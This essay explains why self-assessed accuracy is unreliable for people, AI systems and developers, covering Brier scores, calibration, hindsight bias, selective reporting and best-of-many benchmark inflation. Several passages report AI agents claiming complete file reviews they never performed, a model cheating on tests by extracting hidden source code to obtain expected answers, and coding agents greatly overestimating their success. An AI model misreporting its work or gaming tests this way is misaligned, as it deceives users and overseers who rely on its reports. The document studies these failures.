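# Why self-assessed accuracy is unreliable for AI systems and their developers

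## What it means to keep one's own score

Self-assessment means judging one's own accuracy or success. People do it when they look back on their predictions, and companies do it when they publish test results for their own products. A large language model, an AI program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it, can also report on a task it has just attempted, often giving a percentage chance that the work is right. In all these cases, the accuracy figure comes from the party being judged, and often nobody else has the records needed to check it.

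Grading one's own predictions is not inherently dishonest. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions and grades them a year later. By the 2026 edition, it had graded 69 predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It leaves the original wording unchanged, gives a reason for every verdict and advises readers to be suspicious of the partial hits. Even with this care, the accuracy rate depends on how partial hits are counted. It is 48% if they earn no credit, 57% if they earn half credit and 67% if they earn full credit.

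### The four steps behind an accuracy figure

A self-assessed accuracy figure depends on what the forecaster wrote down beforehand, what was kept on file or remembered, which cases were counted, and how someone graded the unclear ones. An error in any one of these steps can change the result.

When a forecast is loosely worded, people can still argue about whether it came true after its date has passed. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, said he expected AI to be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He did not specify whose code he meant or how to count it. Later that year he told an interviewer that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it works with, then added that it held on many teams, not uniformly. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, disagreed.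 It estimated the share at around 50% of the code that Anthropic's staff merged into shared projects, and perhaps closer to 90% if scripts that were run once and thrown away also count. These estimates were based on interviews and private conversations. If the forecast had specified merged lines at one company, both sides would at least have been arguing about the same quantity.

A forecaster who kept no written record has to keep score from memory. A complete record lists every forecast or test, including those that failed and those the forecaster dropped, so a folder of published predictions may be far from complete. AI agents, which are models that work through a task by opening files and running commands, can keep a complete record more easily than people because the software around them can log every action. But a user who reads only the agent's closing message cannot tell whether it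 matches the log.

The choice of test cases can affect an accuracy figure more than how each case is scored. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Workado, which had advertised its detector for AI-written text as more than 98% accurate across all types of such text. According to the complaint that the agency summarised in *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the company lacked evidence for the claim, and the detector's model had learned to classify only academic writing. The detector was right about 53% of the time on other kinds of AI-written text. Even if it did reach 98% on academic essays, a customer with marketing copy could have learned almost nothing from that figure. Easy cases inflate a forecaster's accuracy in the same way. *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists, warns that the most common outcome dominates simple accuracy, so anyone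 who says "no" every day to a rare kind of weather will nearly always be right.

Keeping one's own score includes deciding how to grade unclear cases, which can change the result substantially. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In some runs the model cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's usual rule counts those runs as failures, which gave an estimate of about 11 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave over 270. METR regarded none of the three as a robust measurement, and the uncertainty range around the 71-hour figure ran from 13 hours to 11,400. METR is an outside party, so independent evaluators face unclear cases too.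 But a self-scorer has a stake in the number when it picks the rule, and need not publish the results the other rules would give.

### Scoring ten forecasts

Suppose a forecaster makes ten predictions, gives each of them an 80% chance, and six come true. The hit rate, the share of forecasts that came true, is 60%. (Meteorologists use "hit rate" for something else, the share of actual events that somebody forecast. They also use "resolution" for a forecaster's power to sort events into groups with different frequencies, whereas in forecasting contests resolution is the decision, after the event, on whether a forecast came true. The contest sense is the one that matters for self-scoring.)

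Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual frequency. About 80% of the things a forecaster gives an 80% chance should happen, but in this record only 60% did. Overconfidence is average confidence minus the success rate, when the difference is positive, so here it is 20 percentage points. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) applied the same definition to eleven models on six sets of questions and found average confidence of 88% against accuracy of 79%. Psychologists divide human overconfidence into overestimation (thinking oneself better than one is), overplacement (thinking oneself better than others) and overprecision (being too sure of knowing the truth). A question about confidence in a single answer cannot separate overestimation from overprecision.

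Ten forecasts are also a very small sample. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes ten independent predictions at 80% will, by chance, get six or fewer right about one time in eight. The record is therefore a reason to doubt the forecaster's calibration, but not proof that it is poor.

The Brier score puts the whole record into one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

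BS = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A lower score is better. Each of the six successes adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and each of the four failures adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The total is 2.80, and dividing by the ten predictions gives a score of 0.28. The forecaster who predicted 80% each time did worse than someone who knew nothing and always said 50%, which would score 0.25.

The meteorologist Glenn Brier devised the score for rain forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a rule that would not tempt forecasters to put down anything other than what they believed. The algebra shows why it works. If an event has a true chance q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster has no control over q(1 − q), which reflects how uncertain the event is, and can bring (p − q)² down to zero only by saying q. With a frequency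 of 0.6 and a forecast of 0.8 the two parts are 0.24 and 0.04, which add up to the 0.28 above. A forecaster who claims certainty without the skill to back it, Brier wrote, is "fooling nobody but himself". (His own version added up the errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and all its values are double the modern ones.)

Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to the cases that succeed than to the cases that fail. The forecaster who said 80% ten times showed none. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Different forecasts for the same ten events show how far discrimination and calibration can part:

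| Stated confidence | Confidence minus success rate | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for all ten | +20 points | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| 50% for all ten | −10 points | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 90% for the six that came true, 65% for the other four | +20 points | 1 | 0.175 |

The forecaster in the bottom row is as overconfident on average as the one in the top row but far more useful, because anyone could learn to distrust the 65s. Real models fall between the two. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), a test of agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings, eight models were generally overconfident about their own progress, but their confidence ranked right judgements above wrong ones more often than chance, with AUROC from 0.53 to 0.93. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found a worse case among coding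 agents. Gemini 3 Pro solved 22% of 100 programming tasks, but when the same model reviewed the finished work, its estimates of success averaged 77%, with an AUROC of 0.51.

Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. Kaddour and colleagues rescaled the estimates of another model, GPT-5.2-Codex, and cut its average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. This kind of rescaling keeps the estimates in the same order, so it doesn't improve discrimination. It also requires a set of true outcomes that someone has already recorded properly.

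### Hindsight bias, selective recall, selective reporting and lying

The ten-forecast record can drift well above 60% without a single lie, and the cure depends on how it drifted.

Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning an outcome, to overestimate how foreseeable it was or how clearly one foresaw it. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, give the example of a voter who put Barack Obama's chances at 60% in August 2008 and, after the election, believes they were at least 80% all along. They distinguish misremembering one's forecast ("I said it would happen") from believing that the outcome was inevitable and from believing that one could have foreseen it. A dated note of the forecast corrects the distorted memory but does much less to reduce the sense of inevitability, which comes from having a convincing explanation of the outcome. To reduce that sense, Roese and Vohs recommend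 thinking through other explanations and the other outcomes they might have produced.

Forecasters recall their successes more readily than their failures, so a score counted from memory includes too few misses. This selective recall can distort the score even when the forecaster remembers each recalled forecast accurately. Checking those forecasts more carefully doesn't recover the missing ones, so the forecaster has to count from a complete record.

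Selective reporting can happen even when the record is complete and nobody has forgotten anything. A person or company publishes the favourable results and leaves out the rest, perhaps for reasons that seem good at the time. The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers write down a prediction or test plan before they know the result, with a date and in a place where nobody can alter it. They can still change their minds, but readers can see the changes. Michael and colleagues preregistered their study of model confidence and then listed their departures from the plan. They also disclosed that they had dropped 54 answers in which a model hedged with phrases such as "maybe", because the plan had no rule for scoring them, so readers who think those answers should have counted at least know about them.

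Lying is harder to define and detect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* notes that no definition is universally accepted. *Lying and Deception* sets out the standard philosophical account, in which a liar says something that he or she believes to be false and intends to deceive. Several philosophers now doubt that the intention is necessary, but both versions require the speaker to believe the statement is false. A false accuracy figure is poor evidence of that belief, since forgetting and careless counting can produce the same figure. A liar can falsify even a better notebook, so remedying lying takes evidence that the liar does not control, and some penalty.

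It is often possible to show that a report is misleading without knowing why. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on reviewing sets of files and compared each final report with the log of what the agent had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent had not opened every file, even though seeing a single distinctive line counted as opening a file. Of the reports on those incomplete runs, 52.8% claimed a full review, 27.5% didn't mention the gap and the rest admitted it. The mix varied by model. Claude Opus 5 had 61 incomplete runs, with 36 false claims, 25 admissions and no silent omissions; Grok-4.6 had 82, with 8 false claims, 20 admissions and 54 silent omissions. Another AI model sorted the reports into these categories, so the exact split depends partly on its judgement, but the list of unopened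 files comes directly from the logs.

The FTC's complaint against Workado called the company's accuracy claim false, misleading or unsubstantiated, a charge that does not require proof that the company knew the claim was wrong. The final order forbids Workado to advertise the effectiveness of its detectors unless it has reliable evidence when it makes the claim, and requires it to keep that evidence.

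### People, models and developers

People, AI models and the companies that develop those models all assess their own accuracy, and all can overestimate it, though not necessarily for the same reasons.

People have reasons to want a good score. Roese and Vohs attribute hindsight bias partly to self-esteem, the wish to avoid blame and the need to see the world as orderly. They also list causes that don't involve vanity, such as the way memory absorbs new information and strengthens whatever fits it.

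A model has no career or reputation to protect in the way a person does, and Michael and colleagues offer an explanation for its miscalibration that doesn't depend on motives. They had models guess the age at which a person would die and state the chance that the guess was close enough. When the guess had to fall within one year of the truth, stated confidence averaged 34.2% and the real chance was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the real chance 92.0%. Confidence rose as the questions got easier, but by less than accuracy did, which produces overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. A wish to impress would not explain the underconfidence. Favouritism towards a model's own work does not seem to be the general explanation either. When Kaddour and colleagues had models judge each other's code, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro both rated GPT-5.2-Codex's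 code more highly, and both were overconfident regardless of which model had written the code.

Training may make a model appear vain. Developers commonly adjust models according to human ratings of their answers, and Michael and colleagues point out that if raters prefer an assured tone, this may teach models to express more confidence than they should. Smyth and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning can make models sensitive to graders' apparent preferences, sometimes at the expense of honesty. If so, developers need to fix the training and grading, since asking the model to be modest is unlikely to do much.

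Developers are organisations of people, so they have the same motives as individuals to score themselves generously, and they also have customers and investors to consider. Forgetting is less of an excuse for them, since they usually have the logs. They also choose the tests, the settings and when to publish. The Redwood Research post observed that Amodei had an incentive to suggest both that his forecast had come true and that AI was advancing quickly. The post put more trust in precise figures in Anthropic's system cards, the technical documents that accompany its models, on the grounds that it is harder to make a false statement there than in an interview.

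## How a flattering record arises without lying

The forecaster in the earlier example gave ten events an 80% chance each, and six of them happened. That record has a Brier score of 0.28, worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by always saying 50%. A few ordinary slips can make this record look like a skilled forecaster's, even if the forecaster never says anything he or she believes to be false.

A year later the forecaster adds up the score from memory and forgets one of the four misses. With six hits out of nine, the total penalty falls from 2.80 to 2.16 and the score becomes 0.24. Another missed forecast was loosely worded. The forecaster knows what it was supposed to mean, decides that events bore it out near enough, and counts it as a hit, so its penalty falls from 0.64 to 0.04. With seven hits out of nine, the score is 0.17. The forecaster remembers having doubts about the two remaining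 misses and sincerely believes that the stated figure for each was 60%, which cuts each penalty from 0.64 to 0.36 and brings the score to 0.11.

| State of the record | Came true | Average confidence minus success rate | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written down | 6 of 10 | +20 points | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| One miss forgotten | 6 of 9 | +13 points | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| One unclear miss graded as a hit | 7 of 9 | +2 points | 0.5 | 0.17 |
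| Two remaining misses remembered as 60% | 7 of 9 | −2 points | 1 | 0.11 |

By the third row, the overconfidence has nearly disappeared. The last slip adds discrimination that the written record lacked, because the forecaster now remembers doubting exactly the forecasts that failed.

Any one of these slips would have been enough to beat the coin's 0.25. Forgetting one miss gives 0.24, and either regrading one or softening two gives 0.22. A single slip matters less in a longer record, but habitual slips can still make the record look better than it is. With 100 forecasts and 60 hits, the forecaster would have to forget eight of the 40 misses to get below 0.25.

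The slips do have to go in the same direction. Forgetting a hit instead of a miss would have worsened the score to 0.31, and forgetting at random would have left it about the same. The arithmetic shows how little bias it takes, but only experiments can show whether people have that bias. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence (1999) held that intelligence analysts overestimate the quality of their past judgements, and that self-interest is not the whole explanation. It attributed the bias to the way human minds work, and thought it might be impossible to overcome.

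Loose wording is especially useful to an honest self-grader. In *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* (1982), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff repeats Persi Diaconis's observation about B.D., a man who seemed to have psychic powers. B.D. never specified in advance which result should count as surprising. This gave him many ways to succeed, because some coincidence is far more likely than any particular one.

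### Picking the best of several runs

A developer can overstate a model's ability without forgetting or regrading anything. Some do it by testing many versions in private and publishing only the best score.

A benchmark score is the model's true ability plus some error. If a model gets about half the questions right on a 400-question test, the luck of which questions are on it gives the score a standard error of 2.5 points. (The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score on an endless supply of similar questions.) Suppose that ten versions are equally good. They then differ only in luck, and the one with the highest score is simply the luckiest. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the average size of the overestimate:

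expected overestimate = σ × m_N

Here σ is the standard error and m_N is the expected value of the largest of N random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. *Expected values of normal order statistics* gives m_N as 1.54 for ten draws, so the published score will be about 3.8 points too high on average. The overestimate is 1.4 points with two versions and 2.9 with five, so the first few extra attempts cause most of the error.

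The formula assumes that the versions' errors are independent, which would be reasonable if each version took a fresh set of questions. If all ten take the same 400, an easy set raises all their scores. Arbuzov points out that an error shared equally by every version cannot change which one wins. Shared errors also average out to zero over many tests, so only the part of the error that differs between versions produces an overestimate. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, σ shrinks to σ√(1 − ρ). The 3.8 points become 2.7 at a correlation of 0.5 and 1.2 at 0.9.

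Assuming ten equally good versions also makes the problem look worse than it usually is. When one version is much better than the others, it tends to win on merit. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, simulated a choice among three options. When the true values were identical, the chosen option fell short of its estimate by 0.85 standard errors on average. The shortfall was 0.54 when the true values were one standard error apart, and 0.07 when they were three standard errors apart. The original article gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in the simulation.

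Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the effect on real leaderboards without assuming independent errors. They redrew each benchmark's tasks at random thousands of times, ranked the models again each time, and measured how far the winner's redrawn score exceeded its score on the full set. After scaling for test size, they found that the top scores on 14 benchmarks were 0.09 to 3.86 points too high. The largest figure came from a test with only 50 tasks.

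On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, the estimate was 0.90 points for a snapshot of 173 entries. The simple formula would have given nearly 5 points if all 173 entries had been equally good and their errors independent. Still, 0.90 points is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the benchmark's top score in 2025.

Testing the winner again on new questions removes this bias, provided the developer publishes the second score. Keeping the questions secret doesn't, since a model can be lucky on questions it has never seen. Xu and colleagues checked their correction in a similar way, by picking winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The two scores differed by 2.38 points on average, and the correction reduced the gap to 0.73. Rerunning the winner on the same questions would be a weaker check, because the model's answers may vary but any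 luck in the choice of questions remains.

Scientists can also produce a flattering record through a series of reasonable decisions. Fischhoff describes an experimenter who fails to get the expected effect, notices a plausible flaw in the procedure, fixes it and tries again, repeating this until the effect appears. Fischhoff asks whether the statistical test should cover only the last sample or all of them. An experimenter who happened to start with the final design would never have faced that question.

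### Why a proper scoring rule does not prevent it

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means it rewards forecasters for stating what they really believe about each question in the record. It doesn't govern who decides which questions go in, even when forecasters score themselves.

A forecaster can improve a Brier score, where lower is better, just by declining hard questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, proved that someone with an average score of p(1 − p) should skip every question whose true chance lies between p and 1 − p, even if they know that chance exactly. A forecaster with an average of 0.16 should therefore skip anything between 20% and 80%. Forecasts between 40% and 60% are worse still, because they raise this forecaster's average whatever happens. For example, a 45% forecast scores 0.2025 even if the event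 doesn't occur.

This makes it hard to compare two records, or the same person's record in two different years. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows that a forecaster who always states the correct base rate scores 0.25 on coin-toss questions and 0.0475 on events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who moved from the first kind to the second would seem to have improved greatly. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments about different events.

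Selecting forecasts after the outcome is known does more harm, because it can reward false statements. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulated a forecaster who used the available information as well as possible and an "extremist" who added 2.5 standard deviations to each of those forecasts. Over 10,000 cases, the good forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. If outcomes are predictable enough, the good forecaster still has the lower error on the extreme cases. The paper also cites a general proof that a proper score stops being proper when cases are weighted by their outcomes.

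Forgetting misses is a weighting of this kind. Suppose a forecaster remembers every hit but only a fraction w of the misses. For events with a true chance q and a stated probability p, the remembered penalty is proportional to

q(1 − p)² + w(1 − q)p²

which is lowest when p = q / (q + w(1 − q)). If the events happen 60% of the time and the forecaster forgets half the misses, the best remembered score comes from saying 75%. The record will look perfectly calibrated too, since six hits and two remembered misses make 75%. So this forecaster has learned to be overconfident by paying attention to the score.

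*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by what the forecaster predicted and averaging the outcomes in each group, which avoids selection by outcome. This method needs a complete record, because the forecaster who has lost half the misses would still find the same 75%. Preregistration helps because it fixes the list before anyone knows which forecasts will fail.

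### Why the forecaster does not learn

Fischhoff argued that a flattering score harms the forecaster, even if nobody else relies on it. Whenever people look back on events, he wrote, they are implicitly testing the rules by which they understand the world. A surprise is evidence against those rules. If people underestimate how surprising the past was, they put their rules through "inordinately weak tests" and find little reason to change them.

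The four misses in the ten-forecast record were the reason to doubt the 80% figure. The remembered record contains only two, about as many as a well-calibrated forecaster would have, so it lacks the excess misses that might have prompted a change of method.

Hindsight can teach people the wrong lesson even when they blame themselves. Fischhoff considers decision makers who were caught unprepared by an event and try to reconstruct what they knew beforehand. If the event now seems to have been likely all along, they will blame themselves for not acting on what they knew. They may resolve to act faster next time but keep judging likelihood in the way that failed them. He recommends looking for traces of the original uncertainty, such as a notebook listing the other shares an investor considered before buying. He also notes that people keep seeing patterns in random events partly because their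 records are too incomplete to show that the patterns aren't there.

Distortion can also make a record look worse than it was. Fischhoff warns that journalists and historians are drawn to disasters, and that dwelling on failures makes them seem more common than they were. Other people's memory of a forecaster's record may be as selective as the forecaster's own.

### When self-assessment should beat an outsider's score

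People who judge their own work usually know more about it than outsiders do, including which attempts they abandoned and what an ambiguous forecast was meant to cover. Hutton, Lee and Shu (2012), in *Do Managers Always Know Better?*, found that managers forecast their firms' earnings more accurately than outside analysts when the result depended on management decisions that outsiders would struggle to anticipate, for instance when inventories were abnormally high or the firm was making a loss. Analysts were more accurate when the firm's fortunes moved with the wider economy. The study compared forecasts rather than assessments of past forecasts, but inside information should help with those too.

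Self-scoring is also cheap and fast. A programmer can test new code dozens of times a day and get each result within seconds. Hardly anyone would pay an auditor to grade two hundred small personal forecasts, and a verdict that arrives months later does little to help correct next week's work.

Privileged access to our own minds helps us judge some traits more than others. Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, proposed that people should be better judges of their own less visible traits, such as neuroticism, and that others should be better judges of traits that carry a strong value judgement. WashU's *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010) describes a study of this idea, in which 165 volunteers took an IQ test, joined a leaderless group discussion, gave a speech under stress, and rated themselves and their group members. In Vazire's account for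 the Association for Psychological Science, self-ratings on traits such as intelligence had almost no relationship to reality, and some people rated themselves too low. People close to them often gave more generous ratings, but those ratings still separated the more intelligent from the less. Rescaling the self-ratings would not fix them, because they barely distinguished between the two groups.

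The mean squared error of an estimate is its bias squared plus its variance, so an insider's biased estimate can be more accurate than an outsider's unbiased one. Suppose the true success rate is 60% and an unbiased outsider checks 50 cases chosen at random. The outsider's estimate has a standard error of 6.9 points. An insider who grades every case with a 5-point bias in their own favour has a lower mean squared error, but one with a 10-point bias has a higher one. If the outsider checks 400 cases, the standard error falls to 2.4 points, and the outsider is more accurate than either insider. Grading more cases would not reduce the insiders' bias.

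Real outsiders are biased too. The Center for the Study of Intelligence said that other people underestimate the value of intelligence analysts' work, just as the analysts overestimate it. Self-assessment should therefore do better than outside assessment when the deciding facts are hard to see from outside, an outsider could check only a few cases, and the insider has little opportunity to bias the result. That opportunity is smallest when the list of cases and the grading rule are written down before the results arrive, and the temptation is smallest when no money or reputation depends on the number. An engineer checking overnight whether a change made a program faster may meet all of these conditions. A company announcing a new model has the inside information, but it also has a financial interest in the result because it is selling the model.

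## Experiments on hindsight and memory for one's own forecasts

A forecaster who remembers a failed 80% forecast as a 60% one unintentionally gives themselves a better score. Few people write down their forecasts, so everyday life offers little evidence on whether they misremember in that direction. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, collected written forecasts before US President Richard Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and asked the forecasters to recall them after the trips.

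### Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union

The forecasters were students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and the University of the Negev. They gave a probability to each of 15 possible outcomes of a trip by Nixon, for example that he would meet Mao Zedong at least once, or that the United States and the Soviet Union would agree to a joint space programme. Nobody told them that a memory test would follow.

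After the trip, Fischhoff and Beyth handed out the same list in a different order and asked the students to repeat their original probabilities. Students who couldn't remember a probability had to supply the one they would have given just before the trip. They then marked which outcomes they thought had happened. Their answers often conflicted with one another's and with press reports, so Fischhoff and Beyth sorted the probabilities by what each student believed had happened.

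Only 53% of the forecasters were in class for the second round. Another 23 replied by post, for a total of 116 people. Some students answered about two weeks after forecasting. The report gives a gap of three to six months for the others, although its dates for the postal group are nearly eight months apart.

Fischhoff and Beyth counted how many of each student's remembered probabilities had moved towards the outcome and how many had moved away from it. Among students whose two counts differed, 74% mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. For events they believed had not happened, 57% mostly remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which is close enough to half to be chance. The first effect seemed to grow with delay, from 67% of students after two weeks to 84% after several months, though the difference was statistically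 borderline. For events students believed had not happened, the share fell from 64% to 51%.

Those percentages count people, so they don't show how far the remembered numbers moved. For that, Fischhoff and Beyth took the median remembered probability at each original value and fitted a straight line to the medians. If x is the original probability, the remembered one was about 54 + 0.37x for events the students believed had happened and 7 + 0.63x for the rest. The lines give these values:

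| Probability stated before the trip | Remembered, if the student believed it happened | Remembered, if the student believed it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 13% |
| 30% | 65% | 26% |
| 50% | 73% | 39% |
| 80% | 84% | 57% |
| 95% | 89% | 67% |

These figures are rough because some medians rest on five or fewer answers. The top of the middle column is especially uncertain because few unlikely events happen. But the shifts are large enough to matter for self-scoring. The forecaster who gave ten events an 80% chance, and saw six of them happen, would remember giving 84% to the six that happened and 57% to the four that didn't. Using these remembered forecasts would improve the Brier score from 0.28 to 0.15, even if the forecaster counted every forecast and graded each one correctly.

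Noisy memory alone can't explain the pattern. When people recall numbers imprecisely, they tend to remember low ones as higher and high ones as lower. Because unlikely events mostly don't happen and likely ones mostly do, this shift would usually move the remembered probabilities away from the outcomes. Fischhoff and Beyth found a mild shift of this kind when they combined all the events, and the hindsight effect appeared despite it.

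Because the students misremembered their forecasts, they also lost most of the evidence that those forecasts needed correcting. The original forecasts were fairly well calibrated, except that students believed 10% of the events they had given no chance, and 16% of those they had given 5%, had happened. Among the events they remembered giving less than 30%, they believed almost none had happened. In Fischhoff and Beyth's example, someone who said 30% but remembers saying 50% prepares for the next event they give 50%, and is surprised again by the next one they give 30%.

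### Guessing what one would have said

Fischhoff published his better-known hindsight experiments in 1975, in an article that *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints. Students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups also read a sentence reporting a different outcome as true, so three of the four received a false report. These experiments did not test memory for forecasts.

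Reporting an outcome made it seem more likely in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Students who read only the passage about Nepal put the chance of a British victory at 33.8%, while those who also read that the British had won put it at 57.2%. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known it. Their estimates for the reported outcomes were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who had not known. In a third experiment, 94 students tried to guess the answers of other students who had not seen the outcome. Those who knew the outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't.

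Roese and Vohs call this the hypothetical design, and the Nixon study's method the memory design. Only the memory design tests recall of one's own forecast. The students who read about Nepal had made no forecast about the war to remember. The 9.2-point gap is between two groups of people, and it measures how poorly people imagine not knowing something. This failure matters when a court asks whether a doctor should have spotted a tumour on an early X-ray, or when a forecaster with no written record wonders what they would have said. The gap doesn't show how well people remember a forecast they wrote down.

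A memory experiment also makes error easier to establish, because the remembered forecast can be checked against a record. Someone who learns an outcome may be right to think it was more likely than it had seemed. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of drawing balls from an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue, and putting each one back. After two red and two blue, a fifth draw of blue is a good reason to put the chance of blue somewhat above 50%. But it can't change what the person said before that draw. If the person said 50% and remembers saying 60%, the memory is wrong.

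The Nixon study's results mix faulty recall with guesswork, because its instructions let students who had forgotten a figure work out a plausible one. Later memory experiments used general-knowledge questions, some with numerical answers. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in *Hindsight Bias: On Being Wise After the Event*, describe people who learned that the story of Aladdin came from Persia rather than China and then remembered being more confident of that answer than they had been. Others learned that the Eiffel Tower is 300 metres high and remembered their estimates as closer to 300 than they had been.

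### Three levels and their possible causes

Roese and Vohs arrange their three kinds of hindsight bias in levels, with distorted memory at the bottom, inevitability in the middle and foreseeability at the top. Researchers measure distorted memory by comparing recall with a recorded answer, and the other two by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "no different outcome was possible". The higher levels build on the lower ones. People who believe they foresaw an election result will tend to think it was inevitable, but they can think it was inevitable without claiming to have foreseen it. Roese and Vohs cite experiments in which the levels varied separately, though they call the evidence sparse.

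Someone who misremembers a forecast scores the wrong probability. Feeling that the outcome was inevitable doesn't change a written probability, but it can affect how someone grades a vaguely worded forecast.

Fischhoff and Beyth attributed the distorted memories to anchoring, which is starting from a convenient value and adjusting it too little. A student trying to recall an old probability may try to return to the earlier state of mind but get only part of the way. Another may start from how likely the event seems now and lower that figure too little. Either way, the answer falls between the student's present view and the original forecast.

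In the 1975 article, Fischhoff favored the explanation that people absorb the outcome into the rest of what they know about the event, so effortlessly that they don't notice. His students also rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. Those who had read of a British victory gave an average rating of 5.78 to the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", while those who had read of a Gurkha victory gave it 4.11. If learning the outcome changes how important the facts seem, someone who honestly works through them again will not arrive at their old forecast.

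Blank, Musch and Pohl distinguish between two effects of learning an outcome. It can impair the memory of the earlier answer, or it can bias the attempt to reconstruct an answer already forgotten. They think several processes are involved and that no single theory covers all the findings. Roese and Vohs give more weight to how memory absorbs new information than to failures to retrieve the old answer. In one experiment they cite, people learned that a company's share price had risen or that it had fallen, and the thoughts that came to mind mostly fitted the result they had learned.

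According to Roese and Vohs, an outcome seems inevitable when people have a convincing explanation for it, so even a surprising outcome can increase hindsight bias, but only if people manage to explain it. Their belief that they could have foreseen the outcome depends partly on how easy the explanation feels and partly on pride. Supporters of Benjamin Netanyahu showed more hindsight bias after his defeat in Israel's 1999 election than his opponents did, which doesn't fit the idea that people use hindsight to take credit for good news. Roese and Vohs suggest that bystanders to a bad outcome like to say they saw it coming, while people who had some control over it prefer to say that nobody could have. If so, after a failed product launch, a commentator may remember expecting the failure more than they did, while the chief executive may remember expecting it less.

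None of this fully explains why the Nixon study found so little distortion for events that had not happened. Fischhoff and Beyth thought people may not notice when something fails to occur. They also pointed out that the trips produced fewer concrete results than many observers had expected, so some students may have remembered being surprised by what didn't happen. Everyone who forecast a given trip judged the same list of outcomes, so the experiment can't show whether the finding applies to non-events in general or is specific to Nixon's diplomacy.

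### How large the effect is

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, found average effects of similar size. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) covered 95 studies and found a mean d of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). The statistic d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.39 means that about 61% of the time, a random person who knows the outcome will rate it as more likely than a random person who doesn't. With no bias, it would be 50%.

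Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and reported a correlation of 0.17, which they called small. With groups of equal size, that correlation converts to a d of about 0.35, which is the figure to compare with 0.39. They calculated that the bias might change the decisions of as few as 0% of people and at most 7% to 27%, depending on how familiar the task was and what kind of outcome people learned about. They also took an asymmetry in the effect as a sign that its main cause is how people think rather than what they want to believe.

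General-knowledge questions produced larger effects than real events and case histories in the 2004 analysis, and the 1991 analysis also suggested that such questions can inflate the result. The Aladdin and Eiffel Tower experiments may therefore exaggerate how badly people remember forecasts about the world. Roese and Vohs read the mixed evidence on expertise as showing that it doesn't reliably protect against hindsight bias. The averages from the 1991 and 2004 analyses cover hindsight research in general, so they don't measure how much people misremember their own recorded forecasts. The Nixon study is more direct evidence of that, but it is old and small, and nearly half of its forecasters were missing from the second classroom session.

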